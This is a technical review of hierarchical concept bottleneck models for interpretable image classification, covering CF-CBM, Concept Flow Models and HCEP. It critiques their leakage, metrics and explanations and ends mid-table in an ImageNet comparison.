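The 53 active attributes are hard to reconcile with the 93 in the earlier table. If an average patch has 93 active attributes, the whole photograph must have at least that many if activity in one patch is enough for an attribute to count. The matching test probably used a stricter rule to combine the patches.

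### Marking the model against its own table

The largest improvement, in the per-class index on CUB, is also the least trustworthy, because the answer key and the table inside the mask both summarise the same human labels by class. If the high level activated only the correct species, the table would permit exactly the attributes in the answer key, and the patches could not add a wrong one.

Saralajew and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model trained on CUB's usual class-level labels recognises the species, looks up its labels and gets every concept right without examining any attributes. CF-CBM is far from this extreme, with about 100 species active at once, but any step towards it improves the index score.

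Class labels are also a poor guide to what a photograph shows. Saralajew and colleagues found that, in the 112-attribute version of CUB, class labels agree with the photograph's own labels on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to labels that annotators marked as definite raised this only to about 84%. The bird's pose hides some typical attributes. Others vary within a species, for example between males and females, and the majority vote removes the rarer form. Annotators also make mistakes, such as marking the tail in a picture of a head.

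The per-photograph index is therefore the better evidence, although it is not wholly independent of the table, which summarises labels of the same kind. The index shows a real but moderate improvement on CUB.

### Smaller patches and a weaker penalty

Panousis and colleagues varied two settings on CUB. The first was the number of patches:

| Patches | Low-level accuracy | Attributes active | Jaccard, per photograph | Jaccard, per class |
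|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.70% | 35.27% | 16.6% | 27.2% |
| 9 | 72.00% | 27.0% | 16.1% | 27.2% |
| 16 | 73.20% | 29.8% | 17.6% | 32.5% |
| 64 | 73.40% | 29.0% | 18.0% | 31.5% |
| 256 | 73.40% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 27.4% |

They conclude that 16 or 64 patches match the attributes best, but the support comes mainly from the per-class index, since the per-photograph index varies by less than two points. They also conclude, correctly, that accuracy cannot be used to measure interpretability, because accuracy barely changes.

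The second setting was α, the prior probability that a concept is on. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.1 weakens the pressure towards short lists. Low-level accuracy stayed at about 73%, while the share of active attributes rose from 29.8% to 37% and the per-photograph index fell from 17.6% to 16.5%. With α = 1, which favours leaving every concept on, accuracy fell to 69.15% and the index to 15.6%. Shorter lists agreed slightly better with the annotators without reducing accuracy.

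Both experiments also bear on a question that Panousis and colleagues did not test directly, namely why the link helps so much.

### Useful context or a class guess?

Panousis and colleagues suggest that the link gives the patches context about which attributes are relevant, as in their example of fur and feathers. A less flattering explanation could be leakage through the mask. The high-level concepts are class names, and the high level alone identifies 79.5% of the birds. The mask could pass the high level's guess at the class to the low level, where it would look like a finding about bills and bellies.

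The three invented birds from the previous section show how it could happen. CLIP may still give a patch that contains only a white belly 0.21 for long bill and 0.22 for webbed feet. In this example, the switches for both concepts are on, the kingfisher's total is ten times the score for long bill, and the gull's total is ten times the score for webbed feet. Without the link, "gull" wins by 2.2 to 2.1. If the high level activates only "kingfisher", the mask sets webbed feet to zero and multiplies long bill by 1/3, so "kingfisher" wins by 0.7 to 0. If it activates only "gull", "gull" wins by 0.73 to 0. The explanation for "kingfisher" would be "long bill", even though the patch is the same in both cases and shows neither a bill nor feet.

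Such a code is easy to learn because a switch changes an attribute's score far more than the picture does. Turning an attribute off changes its score by about 0.2, while most of CLIP's scores for CUB patches fall within a range of 0.05.

Several published results suggest that information about the whole image drives the gain. On ImageNet, the linked low level reaches 78.45%, well above the 62.85% of a linear classifier that receives the raw patch vectors. Switches can also take a model past that classifier's accuracy, because they let it draw distinctions that a linear classifier cannot. On CUB, adding switches to the unlinked low level raised its accuracy from 39.05% to 59.62%, past the linear classifier's 47.80%. That increase is itself a reason for caution, because a switch only keeps or removes a score, so the added accuracy must come from the pattern of removals. But the unlinked ImageNet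 model also had patch switches and reached only 58.20%. Accuracy rose by the other 20 points when the link was added, and the link's new input is the whole image.

The patch experiment also suggests that the low level did not rely on details in the patches. If it had, its accuracy should have changed when photographs were cut into 256 patches instead of four, because a quarter of a photograph can contain an entire bird, while a 256th may contain a few feathers. Accuracy barely changed, from 73.70% with four patches to 73.40% with 256. By contrast, the concept scorer of Saralajew and colleagues, which had no link to the whole image, lost much of its class information when they limited it to small patches.

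The gain also doesn't depend much on forbidding attributes. With α = 1, about 167 of the 200 species names were active, so the table could have excluded almost no attributes. The low level still reached 69.15% accuracy, nearly ten points above the unlinked version. If the mask keeps the counts described in the previous section, it varies with the set of active names even when it sets no attribute to zero, and the class weights can use that variation.

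The active attributes are often not the ones that best fit the patch. At the high level, names with a higher CLIP similarity were more likely to be active. At the low level, attributes with middling similarity were active more often than those with the highest, though not in every photograph. Panousis and colleagues suggest that the switches make up for a weak classification signal by using a more varied set of concepts. An attribute may therefore be active because it helps to separate the classes, whether or not it describes the patch.

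Some of the ImageNet phrases make this hard to doubt. Panousis and colleagues count a phrase as relevant to a class if it is active in more than 40% of the class's images, and they highlight phrases that the model "discovered" from other classes. In an earlier version of the paper, the discoveries for the Sussex spaniel include plausible ones, such as brown hair, but also an average lifespan of 11 to 15 years. Those for the Arctic fox include "thick fur", but also a short, stubby tail and "found in tropical areas". The last phrase is false of Arctic foxes, so if it helps the model recognise them, it does not do so through its meaning.

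### What is known about masks that carry answers

Researchers had already found this problem in models that explain a prediction by selecting a few input features, such as regions of an image. One network selects the features, another predicts the class from them, and the two train together. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that the selecting network can classify the input and encode the class in which features it selects. If the classes can be predicted without error and there are at least as many features as classes, selecting one feature per example is enough. For example, the network can select feature 7 for every image of class 7, whatever that feature contains.

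CF-CBM has the same features. Its switches are on-off variables trained together with the classifier, and it has exactly one high-level switch per class. A sparsity penalty does not prevent this kind of code, because the code needs very few active switches. Unlike the older models, CF-CBM lets a person inspect the list of active class names and see part of what the mask transmits, although this is of limited help with 100 names on the list.

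The penalty can even make the problem worse. *Hide&Seek* (2026) considers features that matter only because they determine how the model should treat other features. A model can omit them from the explanation without losing accuracy, because they still influence what it selects, and a penalty on long lists then favours omitting them. For example, a bird's overall silhouette might determine which attributes the patches may use but never appear among those attributes. The paper shows that two established selection methods, L2X and INVASE, can still have this kind of leakage.

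A precise definition comes from *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024). A selection method is free of label leakage if

p(y | selected values, the method selected them) = p(y | selected values)

where y is the class. Suppose a patch scores 0.21 for long bill. If learning that the model kept this score makes "kingfisher" more probable, then the act of selection has revealed something about the class. CF-CBM very likely fails this test, because its mask depends on active class names. But so would any mask that uses the whole image to provide honest context. The definition detects that information passes through the mask and leaves open whether the attributes' meanings play any part in its use.

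### A shuffled table

Panousis and colleagues report no control experiment that could separate the two explanations. The simplest one would give each species the attributes of another species chosen at random, so that "brown pelican" might permit the attributes of a woodpecker, and would keep this shuffled table fixed through training and testing. Every species would still have its own pattern of attributes, so the mask could still transmit a class guess, but it would no longer guide the patches toward attributes that fit the species.

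This version has a flaw. In the real table, similar birds have similar attributes, so confusing two gulls at the high level does little harm at the low level. After the shuffle, the same confusion could permit two unrelated sets of attributes, which alone might lower accuracy. A better shuffle exchanges the attributes instead of the species. For instance, every species that had "white belly" in the table would have "long bill", and so on through all 312 attributes. Any two species would still share the same number of attributes as before, and the shuffle would break only the connection between the table and what CLIP finds in the patches.

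If the low level still reached about 73% on CUB after training with such a table, its accuracy would not depend on the real relation between birds and attributes. A fall to the unlinked model's 60% would support the authors' interpretation, and a result in between would roughly show how much each explanation contributes. The test would need several shuffles, since a single one might preserve some sensible pairs by chance. If the per-photograph Jaccard index fell back to about 10%, the better match with the annotators would have come from the table and not from the patches.

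Accuracy alone cannot show how much CF-CBM relies on its mask, particularly as *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* also reports a gain over a flat model without using a mask. This could be tested without new training by replacing every CLIP similarity in a trained CF-CBM with the same constant, say 0.22, so that the class weights could use only the mask. If the model could still name most of the birds, the similarities between patches and attributes, which are supposed to be the evidence, would have contributed little to its decisions.

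## What changes when each decision follows a class tree?

In CF-CBM, the hierarchy runs from a class to its attributes. A Concept Flow Model, which Wang and Paschke published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, arranges the classes in a tree. Each branching point, or inner node, has its own fixed list of concepts, which the model uses to estimate the probability of each branch. A photograph of a cat might go from "animal" to "domesticated" to "cat". Because the lists are the same for every image, the model has no switches whose changing pattern could encode a guess at the class, as the switches in CF-CBM could.

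### A tree without concepts

The idea of multiplying probabilities down a tree of classes came from *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), an earlier model without concepts. The last layer of an ordinary image network contains one weight vector per class. *NBDT* clusters these vectors into a Neural-Backed Decision Tree that places classes with similar weights near each other. Each inner node gets the average of the class vectors below it. To classify an image, the model compares the image's features with the vectors of each node's children, turns the results into probabilities and multiplies them along each path. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet18, the tree reached 77.09% accuracy, slightly more than the original network's 75.92%.

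The nodes get their names afterwards from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. If "dog" and "cat" share a node, its name is the most specific noun that covers both, such as "mammal". A user then sees a sequence like "animal, 90%" and "mammal, 95%", but no reason for either number. Wang and Paschke extend this method by computing those numbers from named concepts.

### Building the tree and filling its nodes

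Wang and Paschke average the CLIP vectors of all training images in each class. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merges the two closest classes or groups until all are joined under a single root. Each merge creates an inner node, so 200 classes produce 199 inner nodes, too many to supply with useful concepts. They therefore remove the nodes created by merging groups that were close together, and attach the children of each removed node to the node above.

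In the main experiments, every tree has exactly four inner nodes after pruning. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", this leaves about three branches per node. On CUB, which has 200 species, it leaves an average of about 51. At least one step on CUB is therefore a choice among dozens of species, much like the choice a flat model makes.

GPT-4.1 names the nodes from the classes below them, using short names that should not overlap. These names play no part in the calculation, so a wrong one does not reduce accuracy and can go unnoticed. In one published example, a belted kingfisher passes through a node named "Songbirds & Passerines", although kingfishers are neither. Wan and colleagues checked their own node names by feeding in classes that the network had never seen. Their CIFAR-10 tree sent 88% of seashore photographs towards vehicles with a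 blue background, mostly ships, so that part of the tree responded to water as well as to vehicles.

Wang and Paschke choose the concepts for each node from the candidate phrases of all classes below it. They use LaBo's phrases for comparisons with flat models and, for the illustrated examples, new phrases that GPT-4.1-mini wrote after seeing training photographs. They delete near-duplicates and phrases that contain a class name. They then fit a regression with a sparsity penalty to predict the classes from the remaining concept scores, and keep the phrases with the largest total weights. This procedure selects phrases that are useful for classification but doesn't check whether they describe the pictures.

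Pooling also limits how well the tree can separate unrelated concepts. Every class lies below the root, so the root's list can include phrases from any class, and every path includes the root. For a bowling scene in UCF-101, a set of still frames showing 101 human actions, the root's most active concepts included a ball kicked by a player and a rider's bent legs. The structure itself excludes concepts from other branches only below the root.

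### From branch probabilities to a class

Each node is a small concept bottleneck model with branches in place of classes. The probability of going from node v to its child j is

p(v → j) = softmax((z Cᵥᵀ) Wᵥ / Tᵥ)ⱼ

Here z is the image vector and Cᵥ contains the text vectors of the node's concepts, so z Cᵥᵀ is a list of cosine scores. Wᵥ has one weight for each pair of concept and branch. The softmax raises e to the power of each branch total and divides by the sum, so the results add up to 1. If the totals are 1.0 for "animal" and 0.6 for "vehicle", and the temperature Tᵥ is 1, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. With a temperature of 0.2, the same totals give 0.88 and 0.12. Training sets a separate temperature for each node.

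The score of a class is the product of the probabilities on its path, multiplied by one more number:

p(class) = b · p(root → v₁) · p(v₁ → v₂) · … · p(vₙ → class)

The class with the highest score wins. The factor b is a positive number learned for each class, and it doesn't correspond to any concept. Leaving it out lowered accuracy from 85.44% to 81.72% on UCF-101, and by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and CUB. A list of concepts therefore leaves out a factor that noticeably affects accuracy on UCF-101.

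Training again uses cross-entropy and leaves CLIP frozen. Wang and Paschke also tried an extra loss for choosing the wrong branch at any node, but it slightly reduced accuracy on all three datasets. Without it, training rewards a high product for the correct class but does not separately penalize a wrong branch at each node.

### Two propositions

Wang and Paschke state two propositions about the number of concepts a tree needs. They support both with informal arguments and experiments and give no formal proofs.

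The first result, on random concepts, assumes that straight boundaries can separate the classes in CLIP's d-dimensional space. For a flat model, it resembles the theorem of Srivastava and colleagues, and the number of random concepts needed is proportional to d. In a tree with m inner nodes, each node needs its own list of that size, so the total is about m times as large. For d = 512 and m = 4, the tree would need roughly 2,048 concepts, compared with 512 for a flat model.

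The claim that every node needs about d random concepts is probably too strong, since telling animals from vehicles may take far fewer than 512 directions. The predicted factor of m nevertheless fits the CIFAR-10 experiments well:

| Random concepts per node | Tree with four nodes | Flat model with the same number in total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 75.95% | 76.86% |
| 32 | 86.30% | 85.49% |
| 64 | 88.94% | 89.68% |

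A tree with 64 random concepts does about as well as a flat model with 16. Random concepts help the tree little because each decision has few of them, and the same is true of a flat model with an equally short list. The tree's practical advantage must therefore be that it stays accurate when its short lists contain meaningful concepts.

The second proposition assumes that each node in the class tree has a small set of r concepts that separates its branches, and that the total budget R is large enough to give every node such a set. The tree can then match a flat model's training accuracy, and a single prediction uses at most ℓr concepts, where ℓ is the number of nodes on the path. In a balanced tree with b branches per node (a different b from the class factor above), this is about (R/m) · log_b m, which shrinks relative to R as the tree grows. The result depends mainly on the first assumption,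 and whether a few phrases can separate several dozen bird species at one node is an empirical question.

### Random phrases and meaningful ones

LaBo represents the flat models here. The main experiments gave flat models and trees the same total number of concepts and used no sparsity penalty. Each random phrase had one to five words from an English word list.

| | CIFAR-10 | CUB | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
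|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total concepts | 60 | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Flat, random phrases | 89.20% | 52.23% | 68.78% | 72.82% |
| Tree, random phrases | 76.46% | 47.08% | 64.89% | 69.61% |
| Flat, meaningful phrases | 90.93% | 65.13% | 69.86% | 72.86% |
| Tree, meaningful phrases | 91.59% | 65.68% | 70.79% | 72.88% |
| Linear classifier without concepts | 94.59% | 71.68% | 75.25% | 73.03% |
| Effective concepts, flat → tree | 57.7 → 6.9 | 358 → 109 | 369 → 92 | 868 → 339 |

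TinyImageNet contains small versions of photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. The ImageNet tree had five inner nodes instead of four. With meaningful phrases, the tree is as accurate as the flat model or up to one point better on all four datasets. With random phrases, it is less accurate on every dataset, by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and three to five points on the others. On ImageNet, the tree with random phrases is only about three points less accurate than the tree with meaningful ones.

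Wang and Paschke summarise the contrast in a measure they call semantic improvement over random concepts (SIR):

SIR = (accuracy with meaningful concepts − accuracy with random concepts) / (accuracy with random concepts)

This gives 19.8% for the tree and 1.9% for LaBo on CIFAR-10, 39.5% and 24.7% on CUB, and 9.1% and 1.6% on TinyImageNet. Wang and Paschke interpret the tree's higher values as evidence that trees rely more on what their concepts mean.

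However, almost all of the difference comes from the denominator and the random-phrase result. If both models used the flat model's accuracy with random phrases as the baseline, the tree would score 2.7% on CIFAR-10, 25.8% on CUB and 2.9% on TinyImageNet, all close to LaBo's values. The baseline is also unstable. Another CIFAR-10 experiment, with 60 random concepts and four nodes, reached 71.86% instead of 76.46%, and using that figure would raise the tree's SIR from 20% to 27%.

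A second difficulty is that the meaningful phrases were selected for usefulness, while the random ones came straight from a pool. In Wang and Paschke's comparison of selection methods, the tree reached 81.25% on CIFAR-10 with meaningful phrases picked at random and 92.26% with carefully selected ones. This suggests that meaning alone adds about five points over the random phrases, and selection adds another eleven. On CUB, the same comparison gives about ten points for meaning and eight for selection. These figures are rough because they combine separate experiments. A fairer test would also let the regression choose the most useful phrases from a large pool of random ones.

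### What the count of effective concepts includes

The most striking interpretability result is the fall from 57.7 effective concepts to 6.9, but 6.9 can hardly be the number of concepts on a whole path. Dividing 60 concepts among four nodes gives 15 per node, and most paths cross at least two nodes. The paper's allocation formula, with its published settings, gives each CIFAR-10 node only seven or eight concepts, but two nodes would still have at least 14. Weights close to zero cannot explain the gap, because nearly every weight in the flat models counted as non-zero.

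The figure probably describes a single branching decision. Srivastava and colleagues defined NEC for a single weight matrix, but a tree has a separate matrix at every node, and these can be combined in more than one way. The CUB figure of 109 is also close to the roughly 100 concepts per node that Wang and Paschke mention for that dataset. A path through two such nodes would involve about 200 concepts, still well below the flat model's 358.

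The same doubt applies to a test on CIFAR-10 that used a sparsity penalty to give both kinds of model an equal NEC. At an NEC of 5, the tree reached 90.66% accuracy, and PCBM, a flat model with concepts from a database of everyday knowledge, reached 85.85%. At an NEC of 3, they reached 90.61% and 84.41%. This is the best evidence that the tree adds something beyond short lists. But if the NEC covers only one step, the tree used more concepts per prediction than the flat model. The two models' phrases may also have differed in quality.

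Even a correct count would not show how much leakage remains. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* describes a version of Srivastava and colleagues' model that used random words as concepts and came close to the accuracy of a network without concepts, with only one or two concepts per prediction. Its training marked each concept as present only in images of its assigned classes, so learning a concept was nearly the same as learning a class. A Concept Flow Model avoids this particular source of leakage because its scores come from frozen CLIP vectors.

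For individual decisions, the same paper multiplies each concept score by its weight, ignores the sign, and counts the fewest concepts that together supply 95% of a class's total. Doing this at each node of a tree would show how many concepts mattered at each step for a given photograph. Published explanations for Concept Flow Models list at most three concepts per step. At a CUB node with about 100 concepts, a list that short may omit most of what determined the branch, as happened when Srivastava and colleagues cut the lists for flat models to five concepts.

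### Deeper trees, and a tree with its concepts removed

When the total number of concepts stays fixed, deeper trees are less accurate because each node has fewer concepts and errors accumulate along the path. With 60 random concepts on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.41% with one inner node, 71.86% with four and 54.05% with nine. Accuracy also fell with depth when the concepts were meaningful. Wang and Paschke therefore treat pruning as a setting to tune, balancing more detailed paths against accuracy.

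Another experiment removed the concepts and let each node work directly on the image vector, which makes the model approximately a Neural-Backed Decision Tree.

| | CIFAR-10 | UCF-101 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with concepts | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |
| Tree without concepts | 94.67% | 93.73% | 72.14% |
| Linear classifier | 94.75% | 94.52% | 72.40% |

Without concepts, the tree scores less than one point below the linear classifier. The tree structure itself therefore has little effect, and the loss of two to nine points comes from requiring each decision to rely on a limited set of phrases.

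### The branch that lost

The displayed explanation of a prediction is its path, with the branch probabilities and the most active concepts at each node. Yet the model computes the probabilities of all branches and compares every class. Suppose that the root gives "animal" 0.6 and "vehicle" 0.4, and leave every factor b at 1:

| Branch | Class | Probability within the branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
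| animal, 0.6 | cat | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| animal, 0.6 | dog | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| animal, 0.6 | horse | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| vehicle, 0.4 | truck | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| vehicle, 0.4 | ship | 0.1 | 0.04 |

"Truck" wins, although the model gives "animal" a higher probability than "vehicle", because the animal node divides its probability among three classes without strongly favoring any of them. If whiskers and pointed ears had raised "cat" to 0.8 within its branch, "cat" would have scored 0.48 and won, even with every number on the truck's path unchanged. Any animal with more than 0.6 of its branch would have beaten the truck. The concepts at the animal node therefore helped to decide the outcome, but an explanation that follows the path to "truck" leaves them out.

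A sparse flat model has a similar gap, since the concepts behind the winning class do not explain why the other classes scored lower. The gap matters more for a tree because Wang and Paschke present the path as isolating the prediction from concepts elsewhere in the tree. Those concepts can still affect whether the truck's path has the highest probability, although they cannot change that probability itself.

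*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) calls an explanation sufficient if all inputs that share it receive the same prediction. A conventional decision tree meets this criterion because it takes one branch at each node and ends at one class. The paper's trees meet it for 57% of the images in CUB, using yes-or-no concepts and eight levels of decisions, and leave the remaining images to an uninterpretable network. The truck's path fails the criterion because the same two probabilities, 0.4 and 0.9, can occur with either the prediction "truck" or the prediction "cat".

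Always taking the likelier branch would make the path sufficient, but it would also make early mistakes final. In the table, such a model would follow the "animal" branch and never reach the truck. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) calls this hard routing and contrasts it with keeping all branches, which requires evaluating every one. Wan and colleagues compared the two methods in their trees and found that keeping all branches was up to 3.3 points more accurate on TinyImageNet but made little or no difference on CIFAR-10.

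The path alone is enough when its product is above one half. The products over all classes add up to 1, so no other class can then rank higher unless the factors b change the order. The four paths that Wang and Paschke publish in full have products between 69% and 99.9%, so the omitted branches probably made no difference to those decisions. Photographs that the classifier is uncertain about are more likely to have products below one half, and these are the ones for which a person most needs an explanation.

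### Orange streaks on a kingfisher

A complete path can still include concepts that are nowhere in the picture. For a correctly identified belted kingfisher, the active concepts included "orange streaks", which the bird in the photograph did not have, and "vocal sac", an organ that frogs have but songbirds lack. These errors occurred even though the language model that wrote the phrases had been shown training photographs.

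Wang and Paschke describe similar cases from other datasets. The bowling scene activated "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards. A painted bunting, a bird with a conspicuous blue head and red breast, got two nearly identical phrases about green wing feathers. A weightlifter performing a clean and jerk activated "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool" at the first node, the latter perhaps because of the word "clean". The final node then correctly listed a barbell with visible weight plates.

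They attribute these errors to the way CLIP matches texts with whole images. Since the weightlifter's class was right despite the poor concepts higher up, they suggest that the quality of concepts near the classes may matter more. The experiments with random phrases are also consistent with a less favourable explanation, that upper nodes may not need meaningful concepts at all. The root of a small tree separates very different groups, and almost any set of directions in CLIP's space might be enough for that.

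Wang and Paschke see the clearest benefit of a path when a prediction is wrong. Their model labelled a parking meter as a reel, and it was visibly uncertain at the second step, giving 69% to everyday objects and 31% to structures and vehicles. The concepts on the path, such as "tactical utility belt", also had little to do with the photograph. Someone checking the prediction would have had two reasons to distrust it and would have known which step to examine.

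How well people use such signals is less certain. Wan and colleagues showed participants three images, one of them misclassified, along with all but the last of their tree's steps. Participants found the error in 237 of 600 responses, compared with 87 when they saw heat maps of important pixels. Guessing would have found about 200, although Wan and colleagues emphasise that the tree's result is nearly three times that of the heat maps. In another survey, people classified very blurred pictures with the help of two models that disagreed. Each model was right in 30% of the examples, but the sequence of steps made the tree more persuasive than its accuracy justified. People followed the tree in 312 of 600 responses and the ordinary network with its heat map in 167.

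## How can an image be described by one path through a taxonomy?

Hierarchical Concept Embedding and Pursuit (HCEP) describes an image by a single path through a taxonomy, such as animal, mammal, cat. Its final classifier receives only the numbers attached to that path, whereas in a Concept Flow Model, concepts outside the displayed path can still decide the prediction. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) bases the method on sparse coding, an older signal-processing technique.

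### Rebuilding an image vector from a few concepts

A CBM scores every concept separately, so "furry", "fluffy" and "soft coat" can all get high scores for the same photograph. Sparse coding treats concepts as ingredients. It looks for a few concept vectors that, multiplied by suitable numbers and added up, come close to the image vector. Once "furry" is in the sum, "fluffy" has little left to contribute. The aim is to find the coefficients z that minimise

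‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here x is the image vector and D is the dictionary, which has one column, or entry, per concept. ‖z‖₀ counts the non-zero coefficients, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The concepts with non-zero coefficients form the support, which serves as the explanation.

There are more than eight trillion ways to choose five concepts from 1,000, so trying every combination is impractical. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) instead chooses entries greedily, one at a time. It picks the entry with the largest cosine to the image vector, ignoring the sign, and subtracts as much of that entry as fits. It then picks the entry closest to the remainder, refits the coefficients of all chosen entries together, and subtracts their weighted sum from the image vector to get a new remainder. It repeats this second step until the remainder is small or it has chosen a set number of entries.

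In an earlier draft, Nguyen and colleagues cite a classical guarantee for this procedure. Without noise, OMP finds the right s concepts if

s < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest cosine between any two entries, again ignoring the sign. With μ = 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five concepts, but with μ = 0.5 it covers only one. Related concepts such as "cat" and "mammal" have similar vectors, so a dictionary that contains both is a hard case.

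### A dictionary of differences

If the entries were the category vectors themselves, the shortest description of a cat photograph would be "cat", which is correct but explains nothing. HCEP's entries are differences, each a child category minus its parent. The root has the vector zero, so the top categories enter the dictionary unchanged. The vector for "cat" is then a sum in which the intermediate terms cancel:

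cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

For an ideal cat vector, all three coefficients are 1. A real photograph's vector differs from the ideal, so its coefficients differ from 1. The cancellation relies only on arithmetic, so it works for any tree, whether or not the tree's groupings make sense.

Nguyen and colleagues represent each class by the average CLIP image vector of its training images, and each higher category by the average of its children's vectors. The names of the classes and categories come from the taxonomy, so a user sees the step "bear → polar bear" rather than a visible property such as "white fur".

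To check what such a step might mean, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-5 write descriptive phrases for all parent-child pairs, then found the phrases whose CLIP vectors were closest to each difference. For the polar bear, most described white fur or coats, but others mentioned white winter plumage and a white cue ball. GPT-5 summarised the list as "thick matte white fur blending with snow". Since the prompt also named both categories, GPT-5 could have written a fitting phrase without the list. These phrases are optional and are not used in the classification.

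### The shape the tree should have

The method works best if the vectors are arranged like the tree. In this arrangement, each category's vector is the axis of a cone that contains the vectors of all its descendants. The cones of siblings should not overlap, so that every class clearly belongs to one branch.

The step from parent to child should also be at right angles to the parent:

(child − parent) · parent = 0

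Moving from "bear" to "polar bear" then adds something new without changing how bear-like the vector is. This condition comes from research on the geometry of concepts in language models. Finally, siblings should be equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron.

This arrangement needs enough dimensions. In a tree with L levels and b children per category, the right-angle conditions on a class at the bottom use up L dimensions. Spacing b siblings evenly takes another b − 1, since a triangle needs two dimensions and a tetrahedron three. The vector space must therefore have

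d ≥ L + b − 1

dimensions. ImageNet's hierarchy comes from WordNet and has 14 levels and at most 25 children per category, so it needs 38. The CLIP version in these experiments has 768.

The bound shows only that such an arrangement can fit, and the cones are the tighter constraint. The paper's way of keeping them apart shrinks their half-angle by more than half at every level. If the half-angle starts at 85°, as in the synthetic data, it falls below about 0.02° after twelve such steps. Other arrangements may be less cramped, but Nguyen and colleagues list this crowding as a limitation of the method and suggest that curved, hyperbolic spaces might suit deep trees better.

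Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well CLIP's ImageNet vectors fit. On average, 4.25% of the categories outside a category's branch lay inside its cone, and the median was 0%. The mean intrusion was only 0.21°, but that average counts every category outside the cone as zero, so the categories inside it lay deeper than 0.21° on average. With more than 1,000 categories, 4.25% is over 40. The median of 0% is nearly automatic if the count includes the classes at the bottom, which have no descendants and therefore no cone.

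The right-angle condition also appeared to hold, since the cosines between parents and the steps to their children clustered around zero, while those for randomly paired categories did not. Only the narrowness of this cluster is evidence about CLIP, because each parent is defined as the average of its children. The steps from a parent to its children therefore add up to zero, and their dot products with the parent's vector average exactly zero whatever CLIP has learned.

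### A cat on a car

HCEP changes OMP in two ways. After each choice, it considers only the children of the last chosen category, and it keeps several partial paths instead of one.

An invented tree has "animal" and "vehicle" at the top and "cat", "dog" and "horse" under "animal". A photograph of a cat sitting on a car has the vector (1, 0.4, 0.2, 0).

| Entry | Vector | Cosine with the photograph | Cosine with the remainder after "animal" |
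|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 0 |
| vehicle | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| cat − animal | (0, 0, 0.3, 0) | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| dog − animal | (0, 0, −0.15, 0.26) | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| horse − animal | (0, 0, −0.15, −0.26) | −0.09 | −0.22 |

Both searches pick "animal" first, which leaves the remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2, 0). OMP then picks "vehicle", so with a limit of two concepts, its explanation for a cat is "animal" and "vehicle". HCEP can choose only among the children of "animal", so it picks "cat − animal" with a coefficient of 0.67. The 0.4 that belongs to the car stays in the remainder.

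HCEP's explanation fits the label better, but "vehicle" is also correct, because the picture contains a car. HCEP assumes that the right concepts for an image form one path from the root, and no single path contains both the car and the labeled object.

The restriction makes early errors more serious. Suppose that the car fills most of the frame and the vector is (0.7, 0.75, 0.4, 0). The first step now selects "vehicle", and a search that keeps only one path could not reach "cat". HCEP therefore uses beam search, which keeps the B partial paths with the smallest remainders. With B = 2, it keeps both top categories after the first step, with squared remainders of 0.65 for "vehicle" and 0.72 for "animal". Adding "cat − animal" lowers the remainder for the "animal" path to 0.56. If the children of "vehicle" match nothing else in the photograph, the remainder for that path stays at 0.65, and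 HCEP selects the path to "cat".

At every step, HCEP extends each surviving path by up to B children, refits all the coefficients on it and keeps the best B paths. The experiments used beams of 8 to 32 paths. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, as long as the right path is still in the beam, the restriction can only help, because it leaves fewer wrong entries that could be chosen instead of the correct one.

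### Minus dog equals plus cat

The published algorithm has a blind spot wherever a category has exactly two children. The parent lies halfway between them, so the two steps away from it are exact opposites. If "mammal" had only "cat" and "dog" below it, then

dog − mammal = −(cat − mammal)

The search ignores the sign of the cosine, and refitting allows negative coefficients. Because the entries for "dog" and "cat" point in opposite directions, a negative coefficient on "dog" fits the photograph exactly as well as a positive coefficient on "cat". If both are classes at the bottom of the tree, their remainders are equal and the path can end at the wrong animal. The classical guarantee also does not apply, because two opposite entries give a coherence of μ = 1. Requiring positive coefficients would remove the tie.

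The prediction can still be right when the displayed path contains such an error. Although a full path ends at a class, HCEP makes its prediction by passing the coefficients to a linear classifier, which can learn that a negative "dog" coefficient means "cat". Information can also leak through the exact sizes of the coefficients, which a list of category names does not show.

### Data made to fit

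Nguyen and colleagues first tested the search on synthetic vectors generated from their own geometric model. The tree had seven levels and three children per category, which gave 2,187 classes and about 3,280 dictionary entries. They drew five vectors per class and added a little noise. The vectors had 50 dimensions, well above the nine that the bound requires.

Precision is the share of a support's entries that lie on the correct path, and recall is the share of the correct path's entries that the support includes. For the cat on the car, OMP's two concepts score 50% on both measures and HCEP's score 100%. On the synthetic data, HCEP consistently scored higher than OMP on both.

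The test confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. Every vector in the test came from a single path, so a search limited to single paths should do better. Every parent had three children, so no two steps from the same parent were exact opposites.

### Twelve photographs per class

The ImageNet experiments compared HCEP with three other methods that use the same categories. OMP searched the whole dictionary of differences without restrictions. The CBM learned to score all entries at once from labelled examples. Hierarchical nearest neighbour started at the root and moved to the closest child at each level, keeping only one path. Each method's output went to a linear classifier, with a limit of 14 concepts per image. The final paper shows the results as charts, but Nguyen and colleagues printed the numbers in their November 2025 draft:

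| | Accuracy, 12 images per class | Accuracy, 50 images | Accuracy, all images | Precision, 12 → all | Recall, 12 → all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
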